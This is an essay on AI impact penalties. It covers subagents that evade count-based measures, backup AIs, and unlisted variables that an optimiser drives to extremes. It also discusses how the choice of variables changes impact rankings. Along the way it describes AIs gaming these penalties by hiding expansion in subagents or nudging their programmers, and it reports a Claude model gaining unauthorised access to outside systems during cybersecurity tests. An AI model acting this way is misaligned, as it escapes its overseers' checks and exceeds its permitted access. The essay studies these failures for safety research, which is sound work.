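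To make this more formal, he imagines a program whose only aim is to gather resources. It sees everything but can pass only a little information to an active copy of itself. The information it chose to pass on would show what was important. This would almost certainly include the existence of a powerful AI, because the AI would compete with the copy for resources.

A sudden drop in the AI's importance could mean that it had failed or that it had created a subagent. If the importance jumped elsewhere, that would point to a subagent. The method could also show whether the AI still controlled the subagent, because in that case changing the original AI's goals would still be valuable. An AI could try to hide by spreading its importance over many independent subagents. To detect this, Armstrong proposes looking for importance that was once concentrated and then dispersed.

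As one commenter noted, this is a definition of powerful things. That may be an advantage, since the designers in the example are worried about power, and Armstrong says that anything the method mistakes for an agent must also be very important. But nobody can carry out the comparison in practice, and it would not produce a count, since one program with access to ten thousand ordinary vans would stand out even though the vans themselves might hardly register.

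The 2016 post *Tackling the subagent problem* distinguishes between preventing subagents from existing, from being created, from having influence and from being independent. Penalizing changes in the number of machines does not fully achieve any of these. The AI can still create subagents if it removes as many other machines, and the number doesn't measure how much influence the subagents have or whom they obey.

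### An AI with a backup

The count can also fail when everyone agrees on what to count and the number changes a lot. Suppose two AIs share the job of building a delivery network that adds 10,000 machines. Each will build half, but if either fails to act, the other will build the whole network. Both do their work, and the number rises to 20,000.

Each AI now compares this with what would have happened if it had done nothing. The other AI would have built the network, so the number would still have been 20,000, and R is zero for both. A single AI that built the same network without a backup would have an R of 10 and lose 5 points.

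Armstrong was the first to notice this problem. Attempts to define causation in philosophy run into a problem with the same structure. The simplest definition is that one event causes another if the second would not have happened without the first. In *Causation As Influence*, David Lewis explains that this definition fails in cases of "redundant causation", where two potential causes are present and either would have been enough. The effect then depends on neither of them, although both may have an equal claim to be its cause. An inaction baseline applies the same test to an AI's impact, so it fails in the same cases.

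Designers could create such a backup without meaning to. Armstrong and Levinstein's baseline is a world in which something blocks the signal that starts the AI. They acknowledge that people in that world would probably just try again. If the second attempt succeeds, the baseline soon contains the same AI doing the same things, so even a catastrophe would count as little impact if the AI started by the second attempt would have caused it too. They suggest that separate methods could stop the AI from taking later attempts into account.

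Waiting longer before the second attempt might not be enough. If people would wait three months, the AI could build a device that does nothing for four months and then takes over every delivery machine in the country. If the AI expects its replacement to build a device set for the same day, the two worlds will look much the same from then on.

An AI might also build its own backup, which adds one system to the count and incurs a penalty of 0.0005 points. A stepwise baseline includes the backup from the next step on. If the AI then receives a large task, it can reason that the backup would have done the task anyway. A baseline of inaction from the start prevents this, because an AI that had never acted would have no backup. That baseline does not help when people supplied the backup.

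The programmers could make the AI consider, while building the backup, how the backup would affect the measured impact of its future tasks. But an AI that minimises its impact across tasks has a reason to influence which tasks it gets. For example, it might try to persuade its programmers to ask for less.

### Many small impacts

Large changes can also come from many AIs that each really do have little impact. Suppose 100 companies each have an AI with the same penalty, and each AI can complete its task by deploying 20 machines. For each AI, R is 0.02 and the penalty is 0.01, which is negligible compared with a task score of 1. Together they deploy 2,000 machines. If a single AI deployed that many, its penalty would be 1, which would cancel its whole task score.

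Armstrong and Levinstein mention the risk that a series of low-impact AIs could together have a large impact. They propose making each AI indifferent to whether the others exist and what they do. Armstrong describes one way to do this in *Utility vs Probability*, which is to change an AI's goal so that it behaves as if a certain event were impossible, without giving it false beliefs.

This would solve the backup problem. If each of the two AIs behaves as if the other were switched off, each expects the number of machines to stay at 10,000 unless it acts, and the penalty applies in full. But it would not help with the 100 companies, because each of their AIs already has an R of 0.02 and would have the same R if it ignored the others.

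Armstrong and Levinstein even use indifference to make a large joint impact possible. In their example, people want to use a laser to deflect an asteroid heading for Earth. A single low-impact AI would refuse to help, since saving the Earth is a large impact. So they imagine two AIs, Alice and Bob, that each care only about worlds in which the other is off. Alice calculates one coordinate for aiming the laser and Bob calculates the other. In the worlds Alice cares about, she expects the laser to miss because Bob's coordinate is missing, so her answer counts as having little impact. The same goes for Bob. People then combine the two coordinates and deflect the asteroid.

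In this case the joint impact is welcome, but the AIs would be just as indifferent to a harmful one. The method also requires that neither AI can see that the other is on. Armstrong and Levinstein warn that if Alice and Bob were robots that could meet, each would have to invent complicated explanations for what it saw, and their behaviour would become undefined. Delivery vans would have this problem because they meet all the time.

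Another approach is to measure the joint effect directly and divide the penalty among the machines. Rustagi and Saisubramanian (2024), in *Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment*, consider warehouse robots that carry shelves through a narrow corridor. One robot with a large shelf causes no trouble, but several at once block the way for human workers. A central monitor calculates a penalty for the whole group. For each robot, it then calculates how low the penalty could have been if that robot had been carrying something else, such as a smaller shelf, while the others stayed as they were. Robots that could have reduced the penalty more receive a larger share of it.

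Each robot then plans again on its own, still putting its task first. In a test where two real robots had to carry simulated chemical samples past coral, the share of states with side effects fell from about 40% to about 10%. The layout made some side effects unavoidable. The share was about 39% with one older method and about 47% with another, which was higher than with no safeguard. The new method also reduced side effects more than these two methods in simulations with many more robots.

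This works well for harm that arises only from a combination, as in the corridor, but it would not help much with the 100 companies. The monitor would count 2,000 extra machines, calculate a joint R of 2, and give each AI an equal share of 0.02, the same as before. To discourage the AIs, the designers would have to raise the penalty weight or make the penalty rise much more steeply as the total grows. The monitor must also be told beforehand which joint effects are harmful, and Rustagi and Saisubramanian assume that this information comes from its designers or from human feedback.

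### The count as a warning sign

The best argument for counting deployed AI-controlled systems is that the number can be a useful warning even if it poorly describes what people care about. Naiff and Goel give the example of the moon. People may not value the moon for its own sake, but its disappearance would greatly affect things they do value. A feature can therefore be a good indicator of impact as long as a large change in it comes with a large change in something important.

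A sharp rise in the number of AI-controlled machines can serve as a warning. If the number rose from 10,000 to 100,000 in a month, something important would almost certainly be happening. But a steady number is no reason for reassurance, because something important could happen without changing it, as in all four outcomes above.

The count might also give an early warning. Naiff and Goel note that for a penalty based on the state of the world, such as twenty billion questions, it makes no difference whether the AI acts directly or through subagents. A long enough list of questions might register what the new machines do. But the count can rise while those machines are still idle, and Armstrong and Levinstein's method depends on catching the AI before it makes any sweeping change.

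A rough definition of the number of AI systems may be good enough. The designers could protect the number of licensed vehicles, the number of control programs on the network and the sales of a certain chip, without deciding which is the true number. An AI that expanded quickly and carelessly would probably disturb at least one of them.

Penalising the count makes it a worse indicator of the AI's expansion. Without a penalty, an AI that wants more power has no particular reason to avoid building machines, so its expansion will probably show up in the count. The penalty gives it a reason to choose better software, stored copies or obedient dispatchers instead.

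This is a reason to show the count to people and leave it out of the AI's score. An AI that expected people to stop it when the number rose would still have a reason to keep the number steady, but mistakes would do less harm. If faulty brakes took 3,000 machines off the roads, somebody would have to make a few phone calls to clear up the false alarm, and the AI would not lose 1.5 points for reporting the fault.

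## Why a finite list leaves harmful changes unpenalised

The designers of the delivery network could keep adding variables, such as the machines' instructions, the number of stored copies and the advice that dispatchers receive. Whether this would ever make the penalty safe depends on two separate claims: that some harmful changes leave every listed variable unchanged, and that an AI looking for the highest score will tend to make such changes. A list with many gaps may do no harm if the AI has no reason to use them.

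### Changes that move nothing on the list

Suppose n numbers describe the world completely and each can vary independently. If the penalty tracks only k of them, an AI can hold those k at their baseline values and still change the other n − k. The worlds with zero penalty form a space of n − k dimensions, which is a line if one number is free and a plane if two are free.

Protecting totals or averages doesn't generally help more than protecting single numbers. Each protected quantity adds one equation, and k equations in n unknowns usually leave n − k dimensions of solutions. A litre of air contains about 2.5 × 10²² molecules, and describing their positions and velocities takes about 10²³ numbers, so n is about 10²³ for the air alone. Protecting Armstrong and Levinstein's twenty billion variables would hardly reduce the number of dimensions.

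One exception is the total distance of all atoms from their baseline positions, a single number that is zero only if every atom is where it would have been. But using this number amounts to putting every atom on the list, which is open to Yudkowsky's objection that every action affects everything.

Harm can go unpenalised only if something people care about can change while the listed variables stay the same. Counting dimensions doesn't show that this happens, because an unpenalised change may matter to nobody, such as two oxygen molecules swapping places in a room. The penalty treats all the worlds in a coarse-grained cell alike, so a list is complete only if no cell contains both a good world and a terrible one. Such a list might need far fewer variables than there are molecules, but they would have to determine, at least roughly, everything that people value, and people disagree about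 what that includes.

In one study of language models, a fixed set of measurements missed changes to a model. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2026) compares a Llama 3 model with a copy in which ten facts had been edited. The edits barely changed the scores on a standard benchmark, which measures how likely a model is to answer "Yes" or "No" to statements in 135 categories of personality and values.

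The researchers then had both models write freely in response to the same prompts. Another language model read some of the answers and proposed descriptions of how the two models differed. A further model used each description to judge which of the two had written answers that the describing model had not seen. On prompts from the same 135 categories, an average of 41 descriptions passed this test. Across all the prompts, the edited model tended to drift towards politics in Belarus, Albania and the Soviet Union, probably because one of the edits concerned the Albanian capital, Tirana. It also treated ordinary prompts as psychological assessments and was more willing to justify harm or deception.

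The differences were modest. With the descriptions that passed on the 135 categories, the judge ranked a pair of answers correctly about 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The benchmark already covered the right topics, but its yes-or-no answers were too coarse to show the change. The open-ended search also missed some differences. In a model that other researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter, Pope and colleagues found no confirmed differences on the personality prompts but about ten on a set of prompts about people and other subjects.

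The study did not test an impact penalty. No penalty applied to changes in the edited model's benchmark scores, so nothing favoured changes that the benchmark would miss. The study supports only the claim that unlisted changes exist and that some of them matter.

### Why an AI would choose them

A small example shows how a penalty can leave an AI with a reason to cause harm. Three quantities, x, y and z, share 12 units of some resource. Each starts at 4 and none can fall below zero. People value all three, and the true value of a world is x·y·z, which starts at 64, the most that 12 units can give. The AI's task is to maximise x. The designers protect y with a penalty of 2 points per unit of change but leave z off the list.

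| Situation | Outcome (x, y, z) | AI's score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI does nothing | (4, 4, 4) | 4 | 64 |
| No penalty | (12, 0, 0) | 12 | 0 |
| Penalty on y | (8, 4, 0) | 8 | 0 |
| Penalty on y, and x counts only up to 5 | (5, 4, 3) | 5 | 60 |
| Penalty on y, and each unit taken from z destroys 0.6 of y | (4, 4, 4) | 4 | 64 |

When only changes to y are penalised, the AI gains one point but loses two for each unit it moves from y to x. It can gain the same point without a penalty by taking the unit from z instead, so it moves all of z to x. This leaves y unchanged, but the world is then worth nothing.

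The worlds with no penalty lie on a line where y is 4 and x and z add up to 8. A system that picked a point on this line at random would leave a world worth about 43 on average. The AI picks the end where z is zero because x is highest there.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell described the general pattern in a short comment, *Of myths and moonshine* (2014). A system whose objective depends on only some of the variables it can affect, he wrote, "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". If people care about one of those variables, they may find the result highly undesirable. Variables aren't always pushed to extremes, because the AI's objective doesn't reward extreme values of z in themselves. The AI drives z to zero only because z is a source of x.

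Optimisation can also turn an unlikely error into a certain one. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an AI that controls two railway switches, which have four possible combined settings. The AI values three of the settings exactly as people do, but it gives the highest value to the fourth, in which the trains collide. Choosing a setting at random would cause a collision a quarter of the time, whereas an AI that reliably picks its highest-valued setting causes one every time.

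### A theorem about omitted attributes

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove a general result of this kind. In their model, L attributes describe the world, people want more of each, and the true value U depends on all of them. Total resource use rises with every attribute and has to stay below a fixed limit. Each attribute also has a minimum. The AI receives a goal that mentions only J of the L attributes, and its score rises with each of those J. It changes the world in any feasible way until its score approaches the highest possible value.

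If the world settles into a final state, every attribute that the goal leaves out is at its minimum there. If one of these attributes were still above its minimum, the AI could lower it a little and use the freed resources to raise an attribute that the goal includes. This would raise the AI's score, so the world could not yet have been in its final state.

That result does not establish how bad the final state is. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore ask when an AI is certain to push the true value below any chosen level, provided that some omitted attribute can fall far enough. They show that this happens exactly when a condition called compactness holds. Roughly, it means that a large enough change in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible with the available resources or worse than the chosen level. Diminishing returns are one common reason for this. If each further unit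 of an attribute adds less and less value compared with the resources it uses, trades that were worthwhile at first eventually become harmful.

Their example is a system that recommends content to users. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but they give the system only the first two as its goal. The total value rises for a while, levels off and then falls. The same happens with every other pair the designers could have chosen.

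The AI in this model has no impact penalty, and its score rises with every attribute in its goal. With a penalty, the score is highest when a protected variable stays at its baseline value. The proof about the final state needs only a small change to cover this case. If an unlisted variable is above its minimum, the AI can lower it and use the freed resources for the task while leaving the protected variables alone, as happens with z in the example with 12 units.

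The philosopher Neth argues in *Against Proxy Optimization* that compactness is the wrong condition for harm. It is too weak in one respect, because true value may not fall if the omitted attributes cannot fall far. Suppose the total value is happiness plus beauty, and the AI maximises only happiness. In Neth's example, limited resources mean that it ends with a happiness of about 4.25 and no beauty. The total has therefore fallen from 6 if both started at 3, but risen slightly from 4 if both started at 2.

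Compactness is also too strong, because it rules out any measure of value that has a lowest possible level. Harm can still occur in such cases. Value in the 12-unit world cannot fall below zero, but the AI destroys all of it. Neth also notes that the result about omitted attributes describes only the end of the process, not how long the AI takes to get there.

The amount of harm depends on how people value the omitted variable. If they cared only about the total x + y + z, reducing z to zero would do no harm, because every division of the 12 units would have the same value. The harm is severe in this example because value is the product of the three quantities, so a world without z is worthless however much x and y it contains.

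Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also examine impact minimisation as a remedy, supposing that the AI must hold every attribute outside its goal exactly constant. If its goal values the remaining attributes correctly, any rise in its score is an equal rise in true value, which rules out the harmful trades. In the 12-unit world, such an AI could do nothing, because all the resources are in use. With two spare units, it could raise x to 6, making the world worth 96.

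This result supports the idea behind impact penalties, but it requires the AI to hold constant every attribute that the designers failed to mention. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that this is difficult when there are many such attributes and nobody knows what they are. Their proof does not cover a penalty on a partial list.

Adding regular decisions by a person gives a stronger result. At each step, the person picks the attribute most worth increasing and the one least worth keeping. The AI gives up some of the second to increase the first and leaves everything else alone. Under further assumptions about value and cost, the world approaches the best possible state. Starting from (7, 3, 2), which is worth 42, the AI would first trade x for z and reach (4.5, 3, 4.5), which is worth 60.75. This works only if the person can tell which attributes matter most at each step and the AI leaves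 the others alone.

### Adding the missing variable

The designers could add z to the list. If the penalty on it is also 2 points per unit, the AI gains nothing by taking from any of the three quantities and leaves the world at (4, 4, 4). But if there is a fourth quantity, w, that nobody thought of, the AI will empty w instead. Yudkowsky calls this problem the "nearest unblocked neighbor". When designers block an AI's best plan, its new best plan may be a very similar one that the rule doesn't cover.

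Suppose there are 100 such quantities, each starting at 4, and the designers protect 98 of them. Of the other two, one is the task variable x, and the AI empties the other. This lets x gain only 4 units, instead of the 396 it could gain without the list. The list therefore prevents most of the harm if the true value is a sum with diminishing returns, but none of it if the true value is a product, because a single empty quantity makes the product zero.

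The unprotected variable may be closely related to one on the list. Lindner and colleagues describe an AI that runs a chemical plant and is penalised for the mass of waste it releases. Several reactions make the same product. The one with the least waste may release mostly toxic substances, while another releases a larger mass of harmless gas. The toxic reaction then receives the smaller penalty. Changing the penalty weight doesn't solve this, because a high weight leads the AI to shut the plant down and a lower one still leaves a risk of toxic waste.

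Even a complete list can fail if the weights are wrong, as happened with the household robot when a displaced chair counted as much as a broken vase. If the designers protect both y and z but deduct only 0.5 points for each unit of z, the AI again ends at (8, 4, 0).

Cross and colleagues prove a related result about goals that count every attribute people value but trade them off differently than people do. They consider the worlds in which no attribute can rise unless another falls. If people would find even one of those worlds terrible, some goal of this kind will lead a sufficiently powerful AI to it. In their example, an AI running a restaurant has a goal that counts both meals served and customer satisfaction, but it may still give up satisfaction completely to serve more meals.

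This shows that such goals exist, but Cross and colleagues note that it does not show how likely training is to produce one. Estimating that would require knowing how probable each possible goal is. Similarly, knowing that a list of protected variables can have a fatal gap is not enough to estimate how often designers would leave one.

A list can also become inadequate over time. Designers write it with a certain set of AI abilities in mind, so it will not cover new things that the AI later learns to affect. A list of permitted changes would be safer in this respect, because it would forbid anything new until someone allowed it. But it would also block many harmless changes that nobody had thought to permit.

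### When a short list is enough

A list is long enough if every harmful plan the AI could carry out scores lower than some harmless plan. This can be true even if the designers have not named every kind of harm. The AI empties z because more x always raises its score, taking z does not change y, and the AI can move the units. Changing any of these facts can make a short list sufficient.

**Bounded goals.** If x counts only up to 5, the AI needs just one more unit. Taking it from z gives (5, 4, 3), which lowers the value from 64 to 60. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* points out that theoretical work often fails to separate such small losses from disasters. It proposes judging an outcome on a scale between the value of a world without the AI, here 64, and the value of a world unrelated to what people want. If a random division of the 12 units represents the unrelated world, its average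 value is 28.8. The capped AI loses about a ninth of the difference between these two values, whereas the AI without a cap ends far below the random division's average.

However, the capped AI has no reason to stop at (5, 4, 3), because the world at (8, 4, 0) gives it the same score of 5. A tiny penalty for every unit it moves would make it stop, as long as the AI can be sure of keeping what it has.

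Uncertainty again gives the AI a reason to take more. If accidents may later remove up to 3 units of x, an AI that holds 5 units might be left with 2, while one that holds 8 will keep at least 5. If there is no penalty for moving units, the AI therefore empties z to build a reserve. With a small penalty per unit moved, it stops once another unit of reserve would add less to its expected score than the penalty would subtract.

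*Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation* makes a similar point about goals with an ordinary target. It begins from Russell's remark and asks whether an AI that only has to make 15 widgets would push anything to an extreme. Suppose its score is −(v − 15)², where v is the number of widgets. Its expected score is then

−Var(v) − (E(v) − 15)²

E(v) is the average number of widgets, and the variance Var(v) measures how much the number fluctuates around that average. Making 15 widgets on average removes only the second term. To raise its score further, the AI has to make production unusually predictable, and it might do this by building spare capacity, taking control of its suppliers or removing people who could interfere. A bounded goal weakens the incentive to cause large unlisted changes, but by how much depends on how uncertain the world is and on what the AI must give up for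 the extra security.

A listed variable can protect an unlisted one through causal coupling, where harming the unlisted variable also disturbs the listed one. Suppose the penalty is 2 points per unit of y destroyed, and each unit the AI takes from z destroys 0.6 units of y. Taking a unit from z then gains the AI one point but incurs a penalty of 1.2, so it leaves z alone, although z is not on the list. At this penalty, any damage rate above 0.5 is enough to deter the AI. Twenty billion questions relies on the same principle. Most large building projects use electricity, so a penalty on a region's electricity consumption could discourage many projects that the designers never imagined.

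The coupling has to hold for the plan the AI chooses. Suppose there is also a careful way to take units from z that destroys only 0.1 of y per unit. The AI would use it to reach (8, 3.6, 0), with a score of 7.2 and a true value of zero. Designers who had studied only the ordinary way of taking z would have thought the list was safe. An AI that compares many plans is likely to find those in which the coupling is weakest.

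The AI must also be unable to repair the damage. If it can put units back into y, it can take one unit from z, use 0.6 of it to restore y and keep 0.4. It ends at (5.6, 4, 0), with no penalty and nothing of value left. Preventing this would require either a penalty that counts temporary changes or a damage rate so high that repairs use up everything the AI gains.

Designers can check a list thoroughly if the system has few possible plans and they know what those plans are. If the AI can move only one unit, it ends at (5, 4, 3) even with an unlimited goal. The household robot in the earlier example had only three routes to the kitchen, and adding the wall to the list was enough to make it take the right one.

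*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives a theoretical reason to limit the capabilities of AIs that pursue a fixed goal defined by outcomes. A humanoid robot controlled by an untrained network is too incompetent to do harm and will probably just fall over, but a superintelligent robot pursuing an arbitrary goal might rearrange the world to achieve it. Under the paper's conditions, a highly capable AI causes a catastrophe unless its designers supply an impractically large amount of information about what they want. Limiting its capabilities by the right amount avoids the catastrophe and still produces something valuable.

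Marklund and colleagues' result does not apply directly to an impact penalty with an inaction baseline, though it seems to count against a finite list of variables, which supplies only limited information. They assume that, once the designers' preferences are given, the AI's goal carries no further information about its environment. An inaction baseline does carry such information, because it depends on how the world would have developed without the AI, and people have already shaped much of that world to suit themselves. But that information helps only with the variables on the list, so the objection still applies to everything else.

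Limiting an AI's options also requires knowing what it can reach, and designers can be wrong about this. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which a Claude model reached the internet from a third-party test environment, or while interacting with one, and then gained unauthorised access to an organisation's real systems. Anthropic found the incidents by reviewing its evaluation transcripts.

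These incidents show how a list could become too short without anyone editing it, although they do not test an impact penalty either, and they do not show that a model was looking for changes outside a list. Designers preparing such an exercise would naturally protect the machines inside the test environment, and few would think to list the systems of three outside organisations.

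## Whether any choice of variables is neutral

Even if two lists of variables are complete and hold exactly the same information about the world, the penalty can rank the same changes by size in opposite orders depending on which list it uses. This is a problem for designers because an AI that can do its task in several ways will lean towards the one the penalty ranks as the smallest change.

### The same outcomes in two vocabularies

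The argument comes from a debate in the philosophy of science about what makes one false theory closer to the truth than another. One proposal was to count each theory's mistakes. The philosopher David Miller objected in 1974 that the count depends on the language. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Truthlikeness* (2001) presents his objection with a weather example. If the day is hot, rainy and windy, a theory that it is cold, rainy and windy makes one mistake, and a theory that it is cold, dry and still makes three. The example then defines weather as "minnesotan" if it is both hot and rainy or neither, and "arizonan" if it is both hot and windy or neither. In a language whose basic words are "hot", "minnesotan" and "arizonan", the first theory makes three mistakes and the second makes one.

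Miller's argument is about theories, but it also applies to an impact penalty if the baseline takes the place of the truth. Suppose a hospital has three generators, A, B and C, all running in the baseline. One list of protected variables records whether each generator is running. Another records whether A is running, whether A matches B (both on or both off) and whether A matches C.

| Outcome | A, B, C running? | Changes | A running? A matches B? A matches C? | Changes |
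|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | yes, yes, yes | 0 | yes, yes, yes | 0 |
| Only A stops | no, yes, yes | 1 | no, no, no | 3 |
| A and B stop | no, no, yes | 2 | no, yes, no | 2 |
| All three stop | no, no, no | 3 | no, yes, yes | 1 |

The second list loses no information, because anyone who knows that A is off and that B matches it also knows that B is off. But suppose an AI has to switch off A for repairs and is penalized equally for each change to a variable on its list. An AI using the first list would leave B and C running, while one using the second would receive a smaller penalty by switching off all three.

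Logic alone favours neither list. The second list uses "matches", which is defined in terms of two generators, but someone who started with that list could just as well define "B is running" as "A is running and matches B, or A is off and doesn't match B".

Designers have a lot of freedom in choosing variables. Three generators have eight possible states, and any scheme that gives each state its own set of three yes/no answers is a complete description. If the baseline is always "yes, yes, yes", there are 140 ways to decide which of the other seven states count as one, two or three changes. Each of those seven states, including the failure of every generator, counts as a single change under some of these schemes, but no scheme can make it count as zero.

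Armstrong and Levinstein's twenty billion questions formula avoids the reversal because both lists sort worlds into the same eight cells and the formula compares only the cells' probabilities. It therefore doesn't measure how different two cells are. If all three generators would certainly run without the AI, R is 1 whether the AI is certain to stop one of them or all three.

### Putting every question on the list

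Designers who didn't want to choose between the lists could include both, along with every other question anyone could ask. But under the physicist Satosi Watanabe's "theorem of the ugly duckling", which Blumson explains in *Does everything resemble everything else to the same degree?*, any two different things have as many predicates in common as any other two. If resemblance depended on the number of shared properties, an ugly duckling would be as similar to a swan as two swans are to each other.

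In the hospital example, a yes/no question about the generators has an answer for each of the eight states, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible questions. Any two different states have different answers to exactly half of them. Stopping one generator therefore changes 128 answers, and so does stopping all three. If the penalty includes every question and weights them equally, it is the same for every plan that changes anything.

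Adding variables can fill the gaps in a short list, but only because somebody leaves other variables out or gives them less weight. The philosopher Nelson Goodman reached a similar result by counting classes of things. He thought that how similar two things are depends on which properties matter to whoever is comparing them. At an airport, a bystander may sort the luggage by shape and colour, the pilot by weight, and the passengers by owner and destination.

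Some writers concluded that overall similarity makes no sense. Blumson instead proposes weighting each shared property by how natural or important it is. The choice between the two matters for an impact penalty, because weighting by naturalness might be neutral between different people's values, while weighting by importance depends on who judges what is important.

### Natural and artificial variables

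Almost everyone would call "B is running" more natural than "A matches B". Some philosophers believe that certain predicates "carve reality at the joints", and that fundamental physics is our best guide to them. This might help to compare scientific theories, but it is not much use to the hospital, because the basic terms of physics include mass and perhaps something far more abstract, but not generators or patients.

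Sometimes both lists are natural. A shop could record the prices of bread, eggs and milk, or it could record the price of bread and the prices of the other two relative to bread. Economists use both kinds of description. If only bread goes up by 10%, one number changes on the first list and three change on the second. If everything goes up by 10%, three numbers change on the first list and one changes on the second.

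Another reply to Miller, from Barnes, appeals to "approximate causal explanation", which is meant to give the same verdict in every language. A similar causal approach might favour the first list of generators if each has its own switch, since the AI can then stop B without changing anything else. But if one master switch controls all three, the causal structure seems to favour the second list, which counts a total power failure as one change. Even if the causal structure shows how easily a change can happen, it doesn't show how much the change matters.

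Miller later extended his argument to numerical predictions, and after thirty years of debate he still saw no solution. Eyre (2024), in *Corroboration and uncertainty*, replies that the rankings reverse only if the numbers have no uncertainty, which never happens in science. A change of variables preserves the ranking when uncertainty is included, at least in some important cases.

An impact penalty could borrow this idea by comparing each change with the normal fluctuations in the baseline. Suppose each of the three prices usually varies by about 1% and they tend to move together, with a correlation of 0.9. The Mahalanobis distance, a standard statistical measure, accounts for both. It is about 2.6 for a 1% rise in the price of bread alone and about 1.0 for a 1% rise in all three prices. These values are the same whichever of the two lists the shop uses.

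The ranking now depends on what usually happens rather than on the list. If the hospital's generators normally fail together, the failure of all three counts as a smaller change than the failure of one alone. That is reasonable for detecting unusual events, but a common event can still be a disaster.

Armstrong ran into the problem of artificial variables while trying to make an AI's good behaviour carry over from one situation to another. In *Presidents, asteroids, natural categories, and reduced impact*, he assumes that an AI behaves well if some event X happens, such as the death of a president, and wants it to behave equally well if X does not happen. He planned to define the AI's goal in terms of natural variables that don't involve X, such as "nuclear war", rather than artificial ones like "nuclear war XOR X", which is true if exactly one of the two happens.

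A ban on definitions that mention X would not separate "nuclear war" from "nuclear war XOR X", because someone who started with the second would have to mention X to define the first. Goodman's best-known puzzle has the same structure. Call something "grue" if it is green and examined before a certain date, or blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, but nobody expects the remaining ones to be blue. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* (2014) explains that learning from past cases requires distinguishing predicates that can be projected onto new cases from those that cannot.

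Armstrong therefore tried to define naturalness by the way beliefs respond to evidence. His test uses a number, here called K, that measures how strongly X and a variable Z go together:

K = (both × neither) / (only X × only Z)

"Both" is the probability that X and Z are both true, and the other three terms are probabilities too. All four may change as evidence comes in. Armstrong would choose the variables for which the logarithm of K has the smallest variance over the evidence the AI expects to find. Suppose X, the president's death, has no connection with nuclear war, and that news from abroad could raise the probability of war from 1% to 90%. If Z is "nuclear war", K is 1 before and after the news. If Z is "nuclear war XOR X", K falls from 9,801 to about 0.01, so Armstrong would choose plain "nuclear war".

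This wasn't enough for the case Armstrong had in mind, a version of the asteroid example in which two AIs each design a robot to aim one coordinate of the laser. He also required that X not make any combination of the variables more than 100 times as likely or less than a hundredth as likely, and that no variable have natural parts that X affects more strongly.

A commenter pointed out that these rules might exclude the task itself. A destroyed asteroid is evidence that one robot aimed correctly only if the other robot was working too, so the connection depends on X. Armstrong agreed that the laser destroying the asteroid could not serve as a natural category, though he thought "the asteroid hits the Earth" could. At one point he wrote that the scheme might have a fatal flaw. The factor of 100 was also unsafe, since it would allow a hundredfold increase in the risk of nuclear war. The suggested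 fix was to reduce the factor to about 2 and make an exception for the asteroid. No test of naturalness produces that exception, so somebody has to decide that saving the Earth is a change worth allowing.

### A measure that doesn't depend on the description

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, once listed properties that an impact measure should have. One was that it should not depend on how an AI represents the world. Two AIs that do the same things with the same effects should calculate roughly the same impact, even if they describe the world differently. A measure that tracks the identities of objects would fail this test, because it depends on how the AI divides the world into objects. Turner has since given up this way of grading impact measures.

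The demand has a practical purpose, since an AI's description of the world may change as it learns. Yudkowsky gives the example of a penalty on moving atoms. If the AI comes to believe that the world contains only quarks and no atoms, it will calculate that nothing it does has any impact. He then imagines a rule that could measure the distance between two outcomes in any model of physics, which he says is already far from trivial.

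People's sense of impact changes with their beliefs too. Naiff and Goel note that someone who loses their religious faith may stop considering private blasphemy serious. The two want an AI's idea of low impact to keep matching what people care about as the AI learns more. This requires more than Turner's condition, which a measure could satisfy by giving the same bad answer under every description.

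A simple count of changed variables cannot meet Turner's condition, as the generators show. The measures that come closer all seem to depend on another choice. Comparing probabilities cell by cell requires choosing the cells, and comparing changes with normal fluctuations makes common disasters look small. Turner's own alternative, a penalty on changes in what the AI could achieve, replaces the list of variables with a list of goals.

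A participant in a later online discussion suggested, with low confidence, that designers may have to pick two of three things: an AI that can have large effects, an impact measure that needs no fixed description of the world, and an impact measure that assumes little about human values. If so, a measure with both of these properties may be possible for an AI that has only small effects. But people usually propose impact penalties because they worry about AIs that could have large effects.

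### The Earth's orbit and the death of everyone

Even if people agreed on the variables, they would still have to decide how much each one counts. In 2021, Armstrong gave an example in which an obvious physical measure, the amount of mass displaced, gives a badly wrong ranking. An AI realises that its actions have pushed the Earth very slightly off balance, which will noticeably change the orbits of the planets within a billion years. By this measure, killing every human being would be trivial by comparison.

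A rough calculation shows how little people would count if impact were mass multiplied by distance moved. The Earth has a mass of about 6 × 10²⁴ kilograms, and all living people together about 4.5 × 10¹¹ kilograms. Shifting the Earth by a thousandth of a millimetre would therefore count as much as carrying every person on it about 13,000 kilometres, roughly the planet's diameter. Killing people where they stand would add almost nothing to the measured impact. An AI with this measure might kill everyone if that helped it to put the orbits back.

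Armstrong concluded that human values define what counts as a "large" or "dangerous" impact. People don't mind some enormous changes, such as different weather worldwide or different children being born because their parents met on a different day. But they care intensely about some physically tiny changes, such as changes in who owns what or whether somebody makes an important invention.

Armstrong also considered a test of safe AI that Yudkowsky had proposed, in which an AI must put two strawberries, identical down to the cellular level, on a plate. The AI might do this with tiny machines that gather materials without disturbing anyone. Afterward, it would still have to decide who, if anyone, may use the machines. Armstrong thought no measure of impact could settle this without information about what people value. He therefore doubted that researchers could first make a powerful AI safe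 in general and then add human values.

The example rules out displaced mass as a measure, but it doesn't show that every value-free measure will fail. Somebody could look for one that ranks human extinction above a change of orbit. Miller's argument suggests that such a measure would be hard to justify, because people can construct a complete description to support almost any ranking. To pick the right description, they would presumably have to start from the judgement that extinction is worse.

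### How much an AI has to know about values

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, accepted that "large" and "dangerous" depend on human values but thought very little followed from this. He argued that any superintelligent AI will contain some information about what people value, and that keeping it out would take real effort. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, already contained a great deal of such information, possibly more than Shah himself knew.

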